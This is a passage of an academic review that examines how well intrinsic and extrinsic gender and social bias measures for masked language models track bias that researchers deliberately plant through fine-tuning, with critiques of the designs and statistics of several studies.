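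(The 2021 study gives a more dramatic example with four occupations, in which the effect size falls from 1.73 to almost zero when more stereotyped occupations replace two of them. Those figures can't be right. With two words in each group, the effect size is at least 1 whenever both male-leaning words score above both female-leaning ones.)

### How well the word scores follow the text

For each fine-tuned model, Schröder and colleagues compared the occupations' scores with the male shares in that model's training text. Averaged over the models, R² was about 0.4 for WEAT and SAME, 0.1 for Direct Bias and close to 0 for MAC. The pronoun probabilities from the manipulation check did better than all four metrics, as expected, since the researchers had kept only models in which those probabilities followed the text.

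WEAT and SAME get exactly the same result because they differ only by a constant factor within one model. SAME, which the group designed to improve on WEAT, therefore does no better on this test.

An R² of 0.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. That is higher than any of the twenty correlations reported by Kaneko and colleagues (the highest is 0.60), but the two measure different things. Theirs are calculated across models, with one score for each of eleven copies. Here each correlation is calculated within one model, with one point for each of 258 occupations, and shows whether a measure finds the stereotype in that model. The larger sample makes each result much more precise, with a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.63 that would run from about 0.55 to 0.70.

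The fit of WEAT and SAME varied widely between models. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models store the planted bias in a non-linear form, which affects their pronoun predictions but barely affects cosine similarities.

They attribute the poor result of Direct Bias to its gender direction. SAME averages the differences between male and female words, while this version of Direct Bias uses their first principal component. The two directions differed by 10.9 degrees on average in models where Direct Bias did about as well as SAME, and by 17.6 degrees in models where it did much worse. The 2024 study shows that a few unusual word pairs can skew the principal component. Of 25 pairs such as "man" and "woman", two had directions in BERT that were very different from the rest, and the principal component mostly followed those two. Without them, it represented the other 23 better.

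Direct Bias's lack of a sign may be a second cause. Suppose an occupation with equal male and female shares has a cosine of 0.1 with the gender direction, a mostly male one has 0.2 and a mostly female one has 0. SAME puts the three in the right order, and the constant shift of 0.1 doesn't affect its correlation. Direct Bias measures only the strength of a bias, so it would rate the mostly female occupation as the least biased of the three.

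### Scores for the whole list of occupations

Schröder and colleagues also gave each model a single score for all its occupations. They compared these scores with the mean, standard deviation and average distance from 0.5 of each model's pronoun probabilities, instead of with the training text.

Only the purpose-built skew score was significantly related to the mean (R² = 0.21). The stereotype score, SAME and WEAT were all significantly related to the standard deviation, the stereotype score most closely.

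The first result follows almost inevitably from the formulas. SAME and Direct Bias drop the sign of the bias, so they should be high for a strongly female or strongly male model and low in between. The WEAT effect size subtracts one group of occupations from another, which cancels any bias they share. None of these was a real alternative to the skew score, whose R² of 0.21 (a correlation of 0.46) is modest for models whose planned means ranged from 0.25 to 0.75.

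A possible reason is that BERT can learn a general lean toward "he" or "she" without changing its occupation vectors. Its output layer has an adjustable constant for every word in the vocabulary, and raising the constant for "he" makes that word more probable in every sentence. A difference between its predictions for nurses and plumbers must come from the context, so learning it is more likely to change the vectors.

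WEAT was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It needs two groups of occupations, and the researchers formed these from ratings of real stereotypes, even though the stereotypes they had planted were random. On average, the two groups would have had the same planted male share, so the effect size could miss a strong planted stereotype that cut across the groups.

The choice of occupations also affected WEAT the most. The researchers rescored each model 100 times, each time with a random half of the occupations, and measured how far the score moved as a fraction of its possible range.

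| Score | Average change |
|---|---|
| MAC | 0.0010 |
| SAME | 0.0016 |
| Stereotype score | 0.0016 |
| Direct Bias | 0.0018 |
| Skew score | 0.0022 |
| WEAT effect size | 0.0397 |

MAC is the most stable measure here, but its scores had almost no relationship with the planted bias, so stability alone is not evidence that a measure works. Dividing by the possible range also favours measures whose scores cover only a small part of it. The WEAT effect size can easily approach its limits, as in the example above, while a SAME score of 1 would require every occupation vector to lie exactly along the gender direction.

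### Random distributions and more than two groups

*So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) applies the design to religion and ethnicity as well as gender. It uses 100 occupations and 165 training templates, many with more context than "____ is a nurse". Some mention more than one attribute, such as "the nurse often visits his family in Europe". It covers two gender groups, four religions (Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu) and five ethnic groups (black, white, Asian, Hispanic and Arab).

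For each occupation, a program puts the groups in random order, draws a share within set limits for every group but the last, and gives the last group the rest. In the setting with the lowest limits, each of the first three religions gets between 1.25% and 20%. Cooks might be 5% Muslim, 10% Jewish and 15% Hindu, which leaves 70% Christian. One randomly chosen gender gets between 2.5% and 40%, and the other gets the rest.

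Each occupation is equally likely to be mostly male or mostly female, so the average male share over 100 occupations stays close to 0.5 in every model. The gender experiment therefore tests almost entirely for stereotype. Sixteen combinations of limits, with five models each, give 80 models. Schröder and colleagues retrained a model if its probabilities for pronouns and other group terms had a correlation below 0.85 with those in the training text, and after five attempts they kept the best one. Squaring 0.85 gives 0.72, which is close to the earlier cut-off of 0.7.

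With more than two groups, an occupation no longer has a single male share to compare with a score. The researchers first calculated the model's probability for each group, normalised over the groups:

*p*(group) = P(word for that group) ÷ Σ P(word for each group)

They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far these probabilities, and the shares in the text, are from equal shares. The divergence is 0 when all the groups are equally likely and grows as one of them dominates. It measures the strength of a bias but not its direction, so an occupation that is 80% male and one that is 80% female both get 0.073 (with base-2 logarithms).

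The table gives each measure's correlation with the bias in the training text. GWEAT extends WEAT to more than two groups. The neighbour test checks whether the words closest to an occupation share its stereotype, and the classification and clustering tests check whether an algorithm can separate the stereotyped groups.

| Measure | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasking probability | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
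| SEAT | 0.64 | – | – |
| Neighbour test | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GWEAT | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| RIPA | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Direct Bias | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Classification test | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Clustering test | 0.16 | – | – |

For gender, SEAT does as well as the model's own unmasking probabilities. The results also resemble those of 2021, when the R² values of 0.4 for WEAT and 0.1 for Direct Bias corresponded to correlations of 0.63 and 0.32. The match is only rough evidence, since the later study ignores direction and uses sentence vectors.

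Two details make the table harder to interpret. SEAT, GWEAT and the last three tests need groups of stereotyped occupations to score a whole model, and the researchers took these groups from the planted probabilities after adding random noise. This imitates a user who roughly knows the stereotypes, but it also gives these measures information that Direct Bias and RIPA don't get. The study also reports separate correlations for single occupations and whole models, and every entry that appears in both sets is identical to two decimals. Two different calculations would be very unlikely to match this closely, so one set may be a copy of the other, and it is unclear whether the 0.64 for SEAT describes single occupations or whole models.

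For religion, Direct Bias and RIPA no longer correlate with the planted bias. The models' unmasking probabilities still have a correlation of 0.65 with the text, which shows that the models had learned the bias. Schröder and colleagues suggest that a model may represent gender along a single line, as cosine measures assume, but attributes with more groups in a more complex way.

The test sentences may partly explain the result instead. Gender had 82 test templates, while religion had only 34 and ethnicity 53, and the researchers' check of how much the results depend on the templates was statistically significant only for gender. But the unmasking probabilities came from the same sentences and did not collapse. The choice of group words could matter more. Some templates express religion through "church", "mosque", "synagogue" and "mandir", and the vectors of these words also reflect differences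 between buildings and regions.

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) write in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* that, judging by earlier research, linear methods should be able to learn attributes such as gender and ethnicity. If so, the weak results for ethnicity may be due to how these measures choose their directions, rather than to a lack of suitable directions in the model.

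### Why the studies disagree about stability

Both studies trained five models on each set of probabilities, which makes it possible to test whether a measure gives similar results when the planned bias is the same. The table shows the average relative difference in a measure's results between models trained on the same probabilities. A difference of 0.1 means 10%.

| Measure | 2021 study | 2023 study, gender |
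|---|---|---|
| Unmasking probability | 0.096 | 0.291 |
| SAME | 0.121 | – |
| WEAT (2021) or SEAT (2023) | 0.150 | 1.358 |
| Direct Bias | 0.306 | 0.358 |
| RIPA | – | 0.361 |

In the 2021 study, WEAT was about twice as stable as Direct Bias, but in the 2023 study its sentence version was almost four times less stable. The main reason is probably that the 2021 study compared the standard deviation of all the word scores in each model, while the 2023 study compared the word scores themselves.

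Suppose one model gives three occupations SEAT scores of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, and a second model gives them 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. The standard deviation is the same for both models, so the 2021 method finds no difference between them, while the 2023 method finds large differences. The middle occupation, for example, changes from 0.01 to −0.01, a difference twice the size of either score. Even reversing the sign of every score, so that male-leaning occupations became female-leaning and vice versa, would leave the standard deviation unchanged.

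Relative differences also become very large when scores are close to zero. Schröder and colleagues explain SEAT's result this way and add that its scores often change sign between runs. Direct Bias can't change sign because it uses absolute values.

The sign changes are still a weakness. In the 2023 design every occupation has a clear majority gender, so a score that changes sign between runs must have the wrong direction in at least one of them, unless the copy learned the wrong direction. SEAT's correlation of 0.64 wouldn't reveal such errors, because the bias it is compared with has no direction. The 2021 test is more relevant for ranking models by the strength of their stereotypes, while the 2023 test is more relevant for deciding whether a model associates nurses with women.

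Some of the variation comes from the models, not the measures. In 2021 each of the five runs used newly generated sentences, so nurses might be 67% male in one training set and 57% male in the next. The unmasking probabilities give an idea of this variation, and SAME was only slightly less stable than they were, at 0.121 against 0.096. SAME was also more stable than WEAT, which fits the theory, because SAME removes the distance between the male and female averages, which can change from run to run.

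### From planted bias to ordinary models

Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, which they revised in 2024, extend SAME to more than two groups. They choose one group as a reference and find the direction from its average vector to that of each other group. They then remove any overlap between these directions, so that no difference counts twice, and combine an occupation's cosines with them into one number:

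SAME(*w*) = √[cos(*w*, *b*₁)² + cos(*w*, *b*₂)² + …]

Four religions give up to three directions, *b*₁ to *b*₃. With two groups there is only one direction, and the formula reduces to the absolute value of the original word score.

This time the researchers used ordinary pretrained models instead of planting a bias. They trained classifiers on the vectors of 22 models and two debiased versions of each, then selected the models with especially high or low bias in the application. In pairs of these models, SAME identified the one with more gender bias 66% of the time on BiasInBios, compared with 51% for WEAT and Direct Bias (guessing would give 50%). They also compared 26 masked models using the gender sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, where SAME was right 17% of the time and WEAT 100%. Schröder and colleagues note that WEAT and CrowS-Pairs both measure particular stereotypes, while SAME counts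 a bias in either direction. But WEAT was always wrong on the sentence pairs about age, and such extreme percentages probably come from very few pairs of models.

Across all the models, the overall scores rarely correlated significantly with bias in the application. The results were better for single professions within a model. When biographies from a profession were closer to the female words, even with names and pronouns removed, the classifier tended to recognise women in that profession more often than men. WEAT and SAME showed this pattern in most models, while the correlations for Direct Bias were scattered around zero.

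## Other ways to plant a known bias in a masked model

Researchers have also planted bias without setting a male share. They have trained models on stereotyped sentences, marked biased answers as correct in a classification task, and used text from communities with known attitudes towards women. These methods come closer to what people usually mean by gender bias, but it can be harder to say how much bias they plant.

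### Retraining on stereotyped sentences

In *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, Zalkikar and Chandra turned the 1,508 CrowS-Pairs items into two training sets. One contains the sentence from each pair that is biased against a historically disadvantaged group, such as women or the poor. The other contains the matching sentences about advantaged groups. They retrained BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa separately on each set, producing eight models. They used the usual task of predicting hidden words and made 30 passes through the data.

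A model retrained on the first set should prefer sentences against disadvantaged groups more than before, and a model retrained on the second set should prefer them less. Zalkikar and Chandra check this with a before-and-after score called BSRT. For each pair, they subtract the score of the sentence about the advantaged group from the score of the other sentence, and they calculate this margin for both the original and the retrained model.

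BSRT = 100 × (pairs whose margin is larger after retraining) ÷ (all pairs)

The table shows three invented pairs.

| Pair | Margin before | Margin after | Larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | No |

The margin grew in two of the three pairs, so BSRT is 66.7. The usual bias score, the percentage of pairs with a positive margin, is 33.3 both before and after, so it doesn't reflect the change.

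BSRT also has a clearer neutral point than the usual percentage. If retraining moved the margins at random, about half of them would grow and the score would be close to 50. Any preference the original model had for common words is part of both margins, so it mostly cancels. Wrong stereotype labels also matter less, because the margin should move towards whichever sentence the model trained on, even if it is not the more stereotypical one.

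### The measures and their results

Zalkikar and Chandra compared the CrowS-Pairs score, AUL and AULA with four measures they had proposed or adapted from earlier work. All four hide one word at a time and compare it with the model's best guess. A sentence's score is the average over its words.

- **ΔP:** the logarithm of the best guess's probability minus the logarithm of the hidden word's probability.
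- **CRR:** 1 − 1 ÷ (rank of the hidden word among the model's guesses).
- **ΔPA and CRRA:** versions of these that weight each word by attention. CRRA also uses the logarithm of the rank.

On ΔP, CRR and ΔPA, a score of 0 means that the model guessed every word correctly. CRRA stays above 0 even then.

One CrowS-Pairs sentence calls the poor ignorant about "how to handle the money they do have". When the researchers hid "money", DistilRoBERTa ranked it fifth among its guesses before retraining and first afterwards, so its CRR fell from 0.80 to 0. In the version about the rich, "money" rose from fourth to second, and its CRR fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Low values on these four measures mean good predictions, so the researchers reverse the subtraction when they calculate the margin for them.

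With four models, two training sets and nine kinds of bias, each measure gives 72 BSRT scores. A score counts as correct if it is on the expected side of 50. The last two columns give the average BSRT for the 262 gender pairs across the four models.

| Measure | Correct out of 72 | Gender, trained against disadvantaged groups | Gender, trained against advantaged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs score | 68 (94%) | 64.9 | 35.9 |
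| AUL | 67 (93%) | 58.1 | 40.6 |
| AULA | 63 (88%) | 59.0 | 43.2 |
| CRR | 72 (100%) | 69.3 | 32.8 |
| CRRA | 71 (99%) | 68.4 | 27.2 |
| ΔP | 72 (100%) | 75.3 | 23.5 |
| ΔPA | 72 (100%) | 74.7 | 25.1 |

Zalkikar and Chandra conclude that their measures are more accurate and more sensitive than the older ones, which they say underestimate the bias that retraining introduces. The table is consistent with the claim about accuracy and sensitivity, but the design can't show underestimation. We know only whether a retrained model's BSRT should be above or below 50, not what it should be, so a gender score of 75 is not necessarily closer to the truth than one of 59.

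### Why AULA did worst here

When Kaneko and colleagues varied the male share of the fine-tuning data, AULA ranked first, followed by AUL and then the CrowS-Pairs score. Retraining on stereotyped sentences reverses this order.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. AUL is behind the CrowS-Pairs score by one result, a BSRT of exactly 50 for gender in BERT, which counts as an error. All five of AUL's errors are in BERT, one of the four models tested. AULA and the CrowS-Pairs score differ on 11 of the 72 results. The CrowS-Pairs score is correct on eight of these and AULA on three. If the two measures were equally good and the results independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

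The errors were also mostly small. The three older measures made 18 errors in total, and in 16 of them the usual percentage of preferred sentences did not change significantly with retraining. The measures mostly failed to detect a change and seldom showed a clear one in the wrong direction.

Zalkikar and Chandra suggest that measures that hide words might do better in their test because retraining teaches a model to predict hidden words. They argue that a measure of what retraining changed should therefore hide words too. Kaneko and Bollegala, by contrast, left all the words visible because applications usually process complete sentences, and they didn't want the effects of hiding words to influence the score.

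This can't be the whole explanation, because Kaneko and colleagues also trained their models to predict hidden words, and AULA came first in their test. The content of the training text probably matters more. Changing the male share mainly changes how probable the gender words are, and the CrowS-Pairs score leaves those words out, while AUL and AULA include them. Training on CrowS-Pairs sentences also teaches a model which words go with which group, and the CrowS-Pairs score measures those associations. Each test seems to favour the measures that most directly capture the change the experimenters made.

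### Testing on the training sentences

The main weakness of this design is that it tests the models on sentences they were trained on. Zalkikar and Chandra set aside 20% of each training set for validation, but their BSRT scores cover all 1,508 pairs, and each model had trained on one sentence from about 1,200 of them. A model that memorised those sentences would predict their hidden words better than those in the matching sentences, even if it had learned no general stereotype.

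One of their examples, a nine-word sentence that attributes a bad temper to a black man, looks like memorisation. Retraining DistilBERT lowered the sentence's CRR from 0.388 to below 0.001. A wrong first guess for any word adds at least 0.5 to the sum over nine words, or 0.056 to the average, so the retrained model's first guess must have been right for all nine. The CRR of the version about a white man also fell, from 0.314 to 0.093, because the two sentences share eight of their nine words.

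ΔP and CRR are also close to the training objective. Training rewards a model for giving hidden words a high probability, and these measures test how well it predicts hidden words in the same sentences, so perfect accuracy partly shows that the training worked. The older measures had less of this advantage because they hide fewer words or none.

Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than the exact training sentences. The error on the validation sentences was lowest after the last of the 30 passes, so predictions for unseen sentences were still improving. But CrowS-Pairs sentences resemble one another in style and subject, and a model can get better at predicting them without becoming more biased.

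Calculating BSRT only on the validation pairs would be a simple fix, although they make up 20% of the data, or only about 50 gender pairs. The researchers could also have scored the retrained models on the 255 gender items in StereoSet, which they used to test the original models. A stronger preference for StereoSet's stereotypes would be much better evidence that a model had learned a stereotype it could apply to new sentences.

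Most CrowS-Pairs sentences against the disadvantaged gender are presumably about women, so training on them also makes the model favour words for women in general, besides teaching it stereotypes. A measure that detected only this general preference could then pass the gender part of the test. Adding the same number of harmless sentences about men would help separate the two effects.

The design also has only two settings for each model, so a measure that detects only very strong bias could get a perfect result. Mixing the two training sets in different proportions would produce a graded series, like the one for the male share, and show whether a measure can rank models whose bias differs only slightly.

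### Planting biased answers in an inference task

The controlled models described so far test intrinsic measures. An experimenter can test an extrinsic measure by planting the bias in the task's labels.

In natural language inference, a model classifies a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The pair "The nurse is playing tennis" and "The woman is playing tennis" is neutral, because the nurse could be a man. A model that treats nurses as women would label it entailment. If the second sentence were "The man is playing tennis", the same model would label the pair contradiction.

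Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, compared two bias measures for this task. The older one is Fraction Neutral. In the version they use, it is the share of answers that are not neutral, so a higher score means more bias. They object that it counts some wrong answers that don't fit any stereotype. For example, a model that answers "contradiction" for the nurse and the woman is wrong, but not because it assumes that nurses are women.

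NLI-CoAL uses three groups of sentence pairs. In the first group, the gender fits the occupation's gender stereotype, as with a nurse and a woman. In the second, it goes against the stereotype. In the third, the occupation has no strong gender stereotype, as with accountants.

NLI-CoAL = (share of entailment in the first group + share of contradiction in the second + share of non-neutral answers in the third) ÷ 3

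To test the measures, Anantaprayoon and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 examples. Half are correct and use occupations without a strong stereotype. The other half have wrong labels, which either follow the stereotype or reverse it. The bias rate, *b*, is the share of wrong labels that follow the stereotype. At *b* = 0.3, there are 4,500 stereotyped errors, 10,500 reversed ones and 15,000 correct examples. The number of errors never changes, so a good measure has to respond to the kind of error.

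The study trained a series of BERT models in each of three languages, using eleven bias rates from 0 to 1. The models had already learned the task from ordinary data. The table gives Pearson's correlation between the bias rate and each measure's scores.

| Language | Fraction Neutral | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.263 | 0.999 |
| Japanese | none (constant score) | 1.000 |
| Chinese | −0.535 | 0.997 |

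(The study marks −0.263 as statistically significant but not −0.535. This must be a mistake, because both come from eleven models and the weaker correlation can't be significant if the stronger one is not.)

These are by far the highest correlations in any of the controlled experiments, but they result almost entirely from the experiment's design. The training and test examples use the same 30 occupations, and each occupation appears in only one kind of training example. A model can therefore learn a fixed rule for each occupation, such as labeling "nurse" paired with "woman" as entailment. The table shows how a model that learned its training labels perfectly would score, along with two models that ignore gender.

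| Model | Fraction Neutral | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at *b* = 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Trained at *b* = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Trained at *b* = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always answers contradiction | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Always answers neutral | 0 | 0 |

Fraction Neutral can't change across the series, because every model gives non-neutral answers to the same two groups of pairs. NLI-CoAL must rise linearly with *b*, because it counts exactly the planted errors. If the same occupation had appeared with both kinds of wrong label, a model would probably have learned the more common one, and the score would have jumped near *b* = 0.5 instead of rising evenly.

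Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that with so few occupations and sentence patterns, any measure might get an almost perfect correlation. They argue that the test is still enough to show that NLI-CoAL is better than Fraction Neutral at excluding errors that don't fit a stereotype. This conclusion is fair, but it also follows from the formulas alone.

The series also fails to reveal two problems with NLI-CoAL. The first is that the model at *b* = 0 gets the lowest possible score even though it has learned that a nurse is always a man. Anantaprayoon and colleagues call these errors non-biased, but they form a consistent stereotype in the opposite direction. The bias rate therefore runs from a reversed stereotype to the usual one, rather than from no bias to full bias.

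The other problem is that a model that always answers contradiction scores 0.67, the same as the most biased model in the series. No model in the series does this, because half of every training set trains the model to answer neutral, but ordinary models sometimes do. One large Chinese version of RoBERTa, which Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained only on ordinary inference data, answered contradiction for 94% of the pairs that fit the stereotype and 97% of those that went against it. It scored 0.938 on Fraction Neutral and 0.634 on NLI-CoAL. The researchers regard the lower score as an improvement and say that the bias of the Chinese models is inconclusive. But 0.634 is higher than the score of every Japanese model they tested, so a reader who saw only the scores, and not the full distribution of answers, would conclude that this model was strongly biased.

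The choice of measure also matters less for ordinary models than the correlations suggest. Fraction Neutral and NLI-CoAL give the same ranking for the five English models and for the four Chinese models, and differ only on some of the Japanese models. In the controlled series, the kind of error changes while the number of errors stays constant, but in ordinary models the kind and number tend to vary together.

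Planting bias through labels gives the experimenter more direct control over the stereotype than changing the male share does. The labels determine how the model treats nurses and women, so the method doesn't rely on a change in word frequencies. A more demanding version would test the models on new occupations or include some models that make many random errors.

### Text with a known leaning but no known amount

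Some researchers have retrained models on text that most people would expect to be either more sexist or less sexist than average. They can predict whether a model's bias will rise or fall, but not by how much.

In *Analysing Effects of Inducing Gender Bias in Language Models*, Gross, Krenn and colleagues trained two copies of BERT, one on more sexist Reddit comments and the other on less sexist ones. The comments came from the manosphere, a loose network of online communities about men's issues, many of them hostile to women or feminism. After removing duplicates, they had about 9 million comments, and a classifier they trained to recognise sexism labelled 1,886,288 of them as sexist. They used these as the more sexist training set, and the same number of comments with the lowest probability of being sexist as the less sexist one.

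Taking both sets of comments from the same communities is sensible because the two retrained models then share most of the changes caused by informal language and new subjects. Comparing BERT with a model trained on sexist comments would mix those changes with the effect of sexism. The two sets probably still differ somewhat in topic, since a classifier is unlikely to label a comment sexist if it doesn't mention women or men.

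The researchers had the models complete 8,604 short sentences such as "every woman is ____" and "the men are ____". Two annotators picked out the negative words among the most probable completions and sorted them into nine categories. The table shows how many different words a model produced only for men and only for women in three of these categories.

| Category | BERT (men : women) | Less sexist text (men : women) | More sexist text (men : women) |
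|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, including insults | 12 : 10 | 10 : 13 | 6 : 29 |
| Objectification | 5 : 3 | 1 : 7 | 2 : 9 |
| Weakness | 4 : 8 | 6 : 2 | 9 : 5 |

The toxicity results are in the expected order, and the model trained on the more sexist text produced 23 more toxic words for women than for men. For weakness, BERT produced more words for women, but both retrained copies produced four more for men than for women. Gross and colleagues link this to the manosphere's view of men as victims of women and to insults between its subgroups. The surplus is the same in both copies, which suggests that the new subject matter caused the shift and that the level of sexism had little effect.

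A measure of hostility and a measure of stereotypes about weakness could therefore rank the three models differently and both be accurate. Anyone using such models to test a measure has to decide in advance which attitude the text should have changed. Many measures cover only occupational stereotypes, which the manosphere comments might affect little.

The counts are also too rough to serve as known amounts. BERT spreads its probability over more words than the retrained copies do, so it produces more varied completions and generally higher counts. The retrained copies had probably also overfitted, since their error on validation text started rising before the end of training. For the copy trained on the more sexist text, the error rose so sharply that the researchers used the version from pass 96 instead of pass 100.

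Faber (2026), in *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model*, tried the opposite approach. She further trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on about 1.26 million words from the feminist magazine *LOVER*. She then placed 500 occupations in the Dutch equivalents of two templates, "____ is a [occupation]" and "The ____ is a [occupation]". She compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the first template, and of "man" and "woman" in the second. Her bias score is the larger probability divided by the smaller, so a score of 1 means the two words are equally likely.

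| | he / she | man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 109.9 | 43.2 |
| Average score after | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Occupations leaning male before | 491 | 493 |
| Occupations leaning male after | 317 | 493 |

The average score fell by 97.5% with the pronouns and 85.1% with the nouns, so the lean became much weaker with both templates. BERTje remained about as good at two standard language tasks. The direction of the lean depends on the template, since 183 occupations lean female with the pronouns but only seven do with the nouns. Faber suggests that sentences with "he" or "she" are more natural and so more common in the magazine.

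Dutch grammar may also contribute. The word "ze" can mean "she" or "they", and it appears 9,162 times in the magazine, compared with 2,096 for "he". Faber counts every predicted "ze" as female. The template requires a singular subject, but training on so many uses of "ze" could still make the word more probable there. Some occupations on her list, such as "acteur" and "schrijver", also have separate female forms ("actrice" and "schrijfster"), so grammar may explain part of the original male lean.

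The magazine's word counts can't serve as a known male share either. Male pronouns make up anywhere from 16% to 50% of the pronouns, depending on how many uses of "ze" mean "she". The nouns are clearer, with 1,098 uses of "man" and 1,863 of "woman", or 37% male. Yet the retrained model still gives "man" a higher probability than "woman" for almost every occupation, by an average factor of more than six. The original model's bias was too strong for a small amount of new text to remove, so the male share of the text is a poor guide to the retrained model's bias.

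Feminist text may also change skew more than stereotype. With the pronoun template, eight of the nine occupations that leaned female before the retraining leaned female more strongly afterwards. The score for fashion models rose from 9.8 to 35.1. A general shift towards female pronouns would have this effect, because it would move male-leaning occupations closer to neutral and female-leaning ones further from it.

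Partisan texts can therefore test only whether a measure moves in the right direction. The model trained on the more sexist comments should score higher than the one trained on the less sexist comments, but there is no correct size for the difference. A correlation would add nothing, because with only two models it is always 1 or −1. A measure that gave random scores would put two models in the right order half the time. It would have only about a 0.1% chance of ordering ten independent pairs correctly, but even ten pairs wouldn't show whether a measure can distinguish a small bias from a large one.

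## What a known proportion does and does not establish

When a measure's scores rise with the male share of the training text, it is tempting to conclude that the measure is accurate. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The male share fixes the bias of the resulting model.
2. The measure targets that kind of bias.
3. Bias from fine-tuning resembles the bias that a model learns in its original training.
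4. A measure that ranks the controlled models correctly also works on other models and predicts harm in use.

Kaneko and colleagues warn that even a measure with a high correlation on their own test may not capture a model's bias sufficiently, and they advise against choosing a measure by these correlations alone.

### From the text to the model

Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, treats dataset bias and model bias as separate constructs. A construct, such as intelligence, cannot be observed directly, so researchers estimate it through proxies such as IQ tests. A CrowS-Pairs score is a proxy for a model's bias. The male share is also a proxy, because it is only one way to describe a text's bias, along with classifiers and surveys.

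Models don't simply reproduce the proportions in their training text. In the pronoun check, copies near the ends of the series favoured one pronoun more strongly than their text did. In other settings, models respond too little to those proportions. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained RoBERTa on the BiasInBios biographies to guess people's occupations. In one experiment they balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation. This hardly affected how well the classifier recognised women compared with men. Across occupations, the disparities with and without balancing correlated at 0.94.

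The male share should have a stronger effect on the copies made by Kaneko and colleagues than on models trained on the biographies, because the copies had to predict pronouns and the biographies had none left in them.

Even a slightly imperfect link between text and model limits what a correlation with the male share can show. Let *a* be the correlation between the male share and the model's actual bias, and *c* the correlation between the male share and a measure's scores. The correlation between the scores and the actual bias must then lie within these limits:

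*ac* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *c*²)]

The table applies this to AULA's correlation of 0.42 for BERT on news, ignoring sampling error.

| Correlation of male share with actual bias | Possible correlation of AULA with actual bias |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.98 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| 0.90 | −0.02 to 0.77 |
| 0.80 | −0.21 to 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.91 to 0.91 |

If "bias" means skew, the top rows of the table probably apply, because the fine-tuned copies' pronoun probabilities closely followed the male share of their training text. Other kinds of bias may be linked to that share much more weakly, in which case AULA's result is weak evidence about its accuracy.

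### The text or the model as the reference

An experimenter could avoid this problem by comparing the scores with the model's pronoun probabilities, which reflect what the model learned. Schröder and colleagues did this for their overall scores but compared the scores of single occupations with the text.

Using pronoun probabilities as the reference would make the test circular, because they are themselves an intrinsic measure. The test would favour whichever measure most resembles them. On many CrowS-Pairs sentences, the StereoSet score compares "he" and "she" in the same gap, so it would have an advantage over AUL even if AUL described the model as a whole more accurately.

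For skew, the choice of reference makes little difference. The average probability of "he" rises along the series, so both references put the eleven copies in the same order and give the same rank correlation. Pearson's correlation would differ slightly because the probabilities don't rise in a straight line. The text is the better reference because it doesn't depend on measuring the model. The pronoun check is then needed only to confirm the order of the copies.

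Circularity is harder to avoid when experimenters use the check to select models, as Schröder and colleagues did. A copy might learn the planted bias in a form that affects its internal vectors but not its pronoun predictions. The check would reject that copy, even though the copy might be a good test for measures based on vectors.

A model's internal vectors and the text it generates can show different amounts of bias. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, compared the gender bias of GPT-2's training text, its internal vectors and 250,000 texts it had generated. The vectors were more biased than the training text, while the generated texts were slightly less biased. They argue that bias in the vectors can have no effect while a model generates text, but then affect its behaviour after fine-tuning. The comparison between the training text and the generated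 texts is more reliable because both were measured with the same counting method. Measuring the vectors required training a classifier, which may explain part of the difference between their bias and that of the texts.

Bommasani and Liang also argue that bias is always relative to a reference. A translation model that exactly reproduces its training data is unbiased relative to that data, but it may be biased relative to some standard for society. They define bias as the distance between the associations observed and those in the reference. For two genders, with *p* as the observed male share and *p*₀ as the reference share, their default formula is:

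bias = |*p* − *p*₀| + |(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*₀)|

The table applies it to four imaginary copies that reproduce the male share of their training text exactly. The value for ordinary news, 0.77, comes from Tan and Celis's pronoun counts.

| Male share of the copy | Bias relative to equal shares | Bias relative to ordinary news | Bias relative to its own training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0 |
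| 0.50 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0 |

The male share is therefore a known amount of bias only relative to a chosen reference. The choice of reference does not affect a test based on correlation if the score is signed, because moving the reference from 0.5 (equal shares) to 0.77 (ordinary news) lowers *p* − *p*₀ by the same amount for every copy. If the score is unsigned, a new reference can reorder the copies. The copies at 0.10 and 0.90 are equally biased relative to equal shares, but the copy at 0.10 is more biased relative to ordinary news.

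### Skew as evidence about stereotype

The male share controls skew, but most tests based on sentence pairs target stereotypes, which even a balanced text contains. The correlation between the male share and how stereotyped a fine-tuned copy is could therefore be near zero, as in the last row of the table for AULA.

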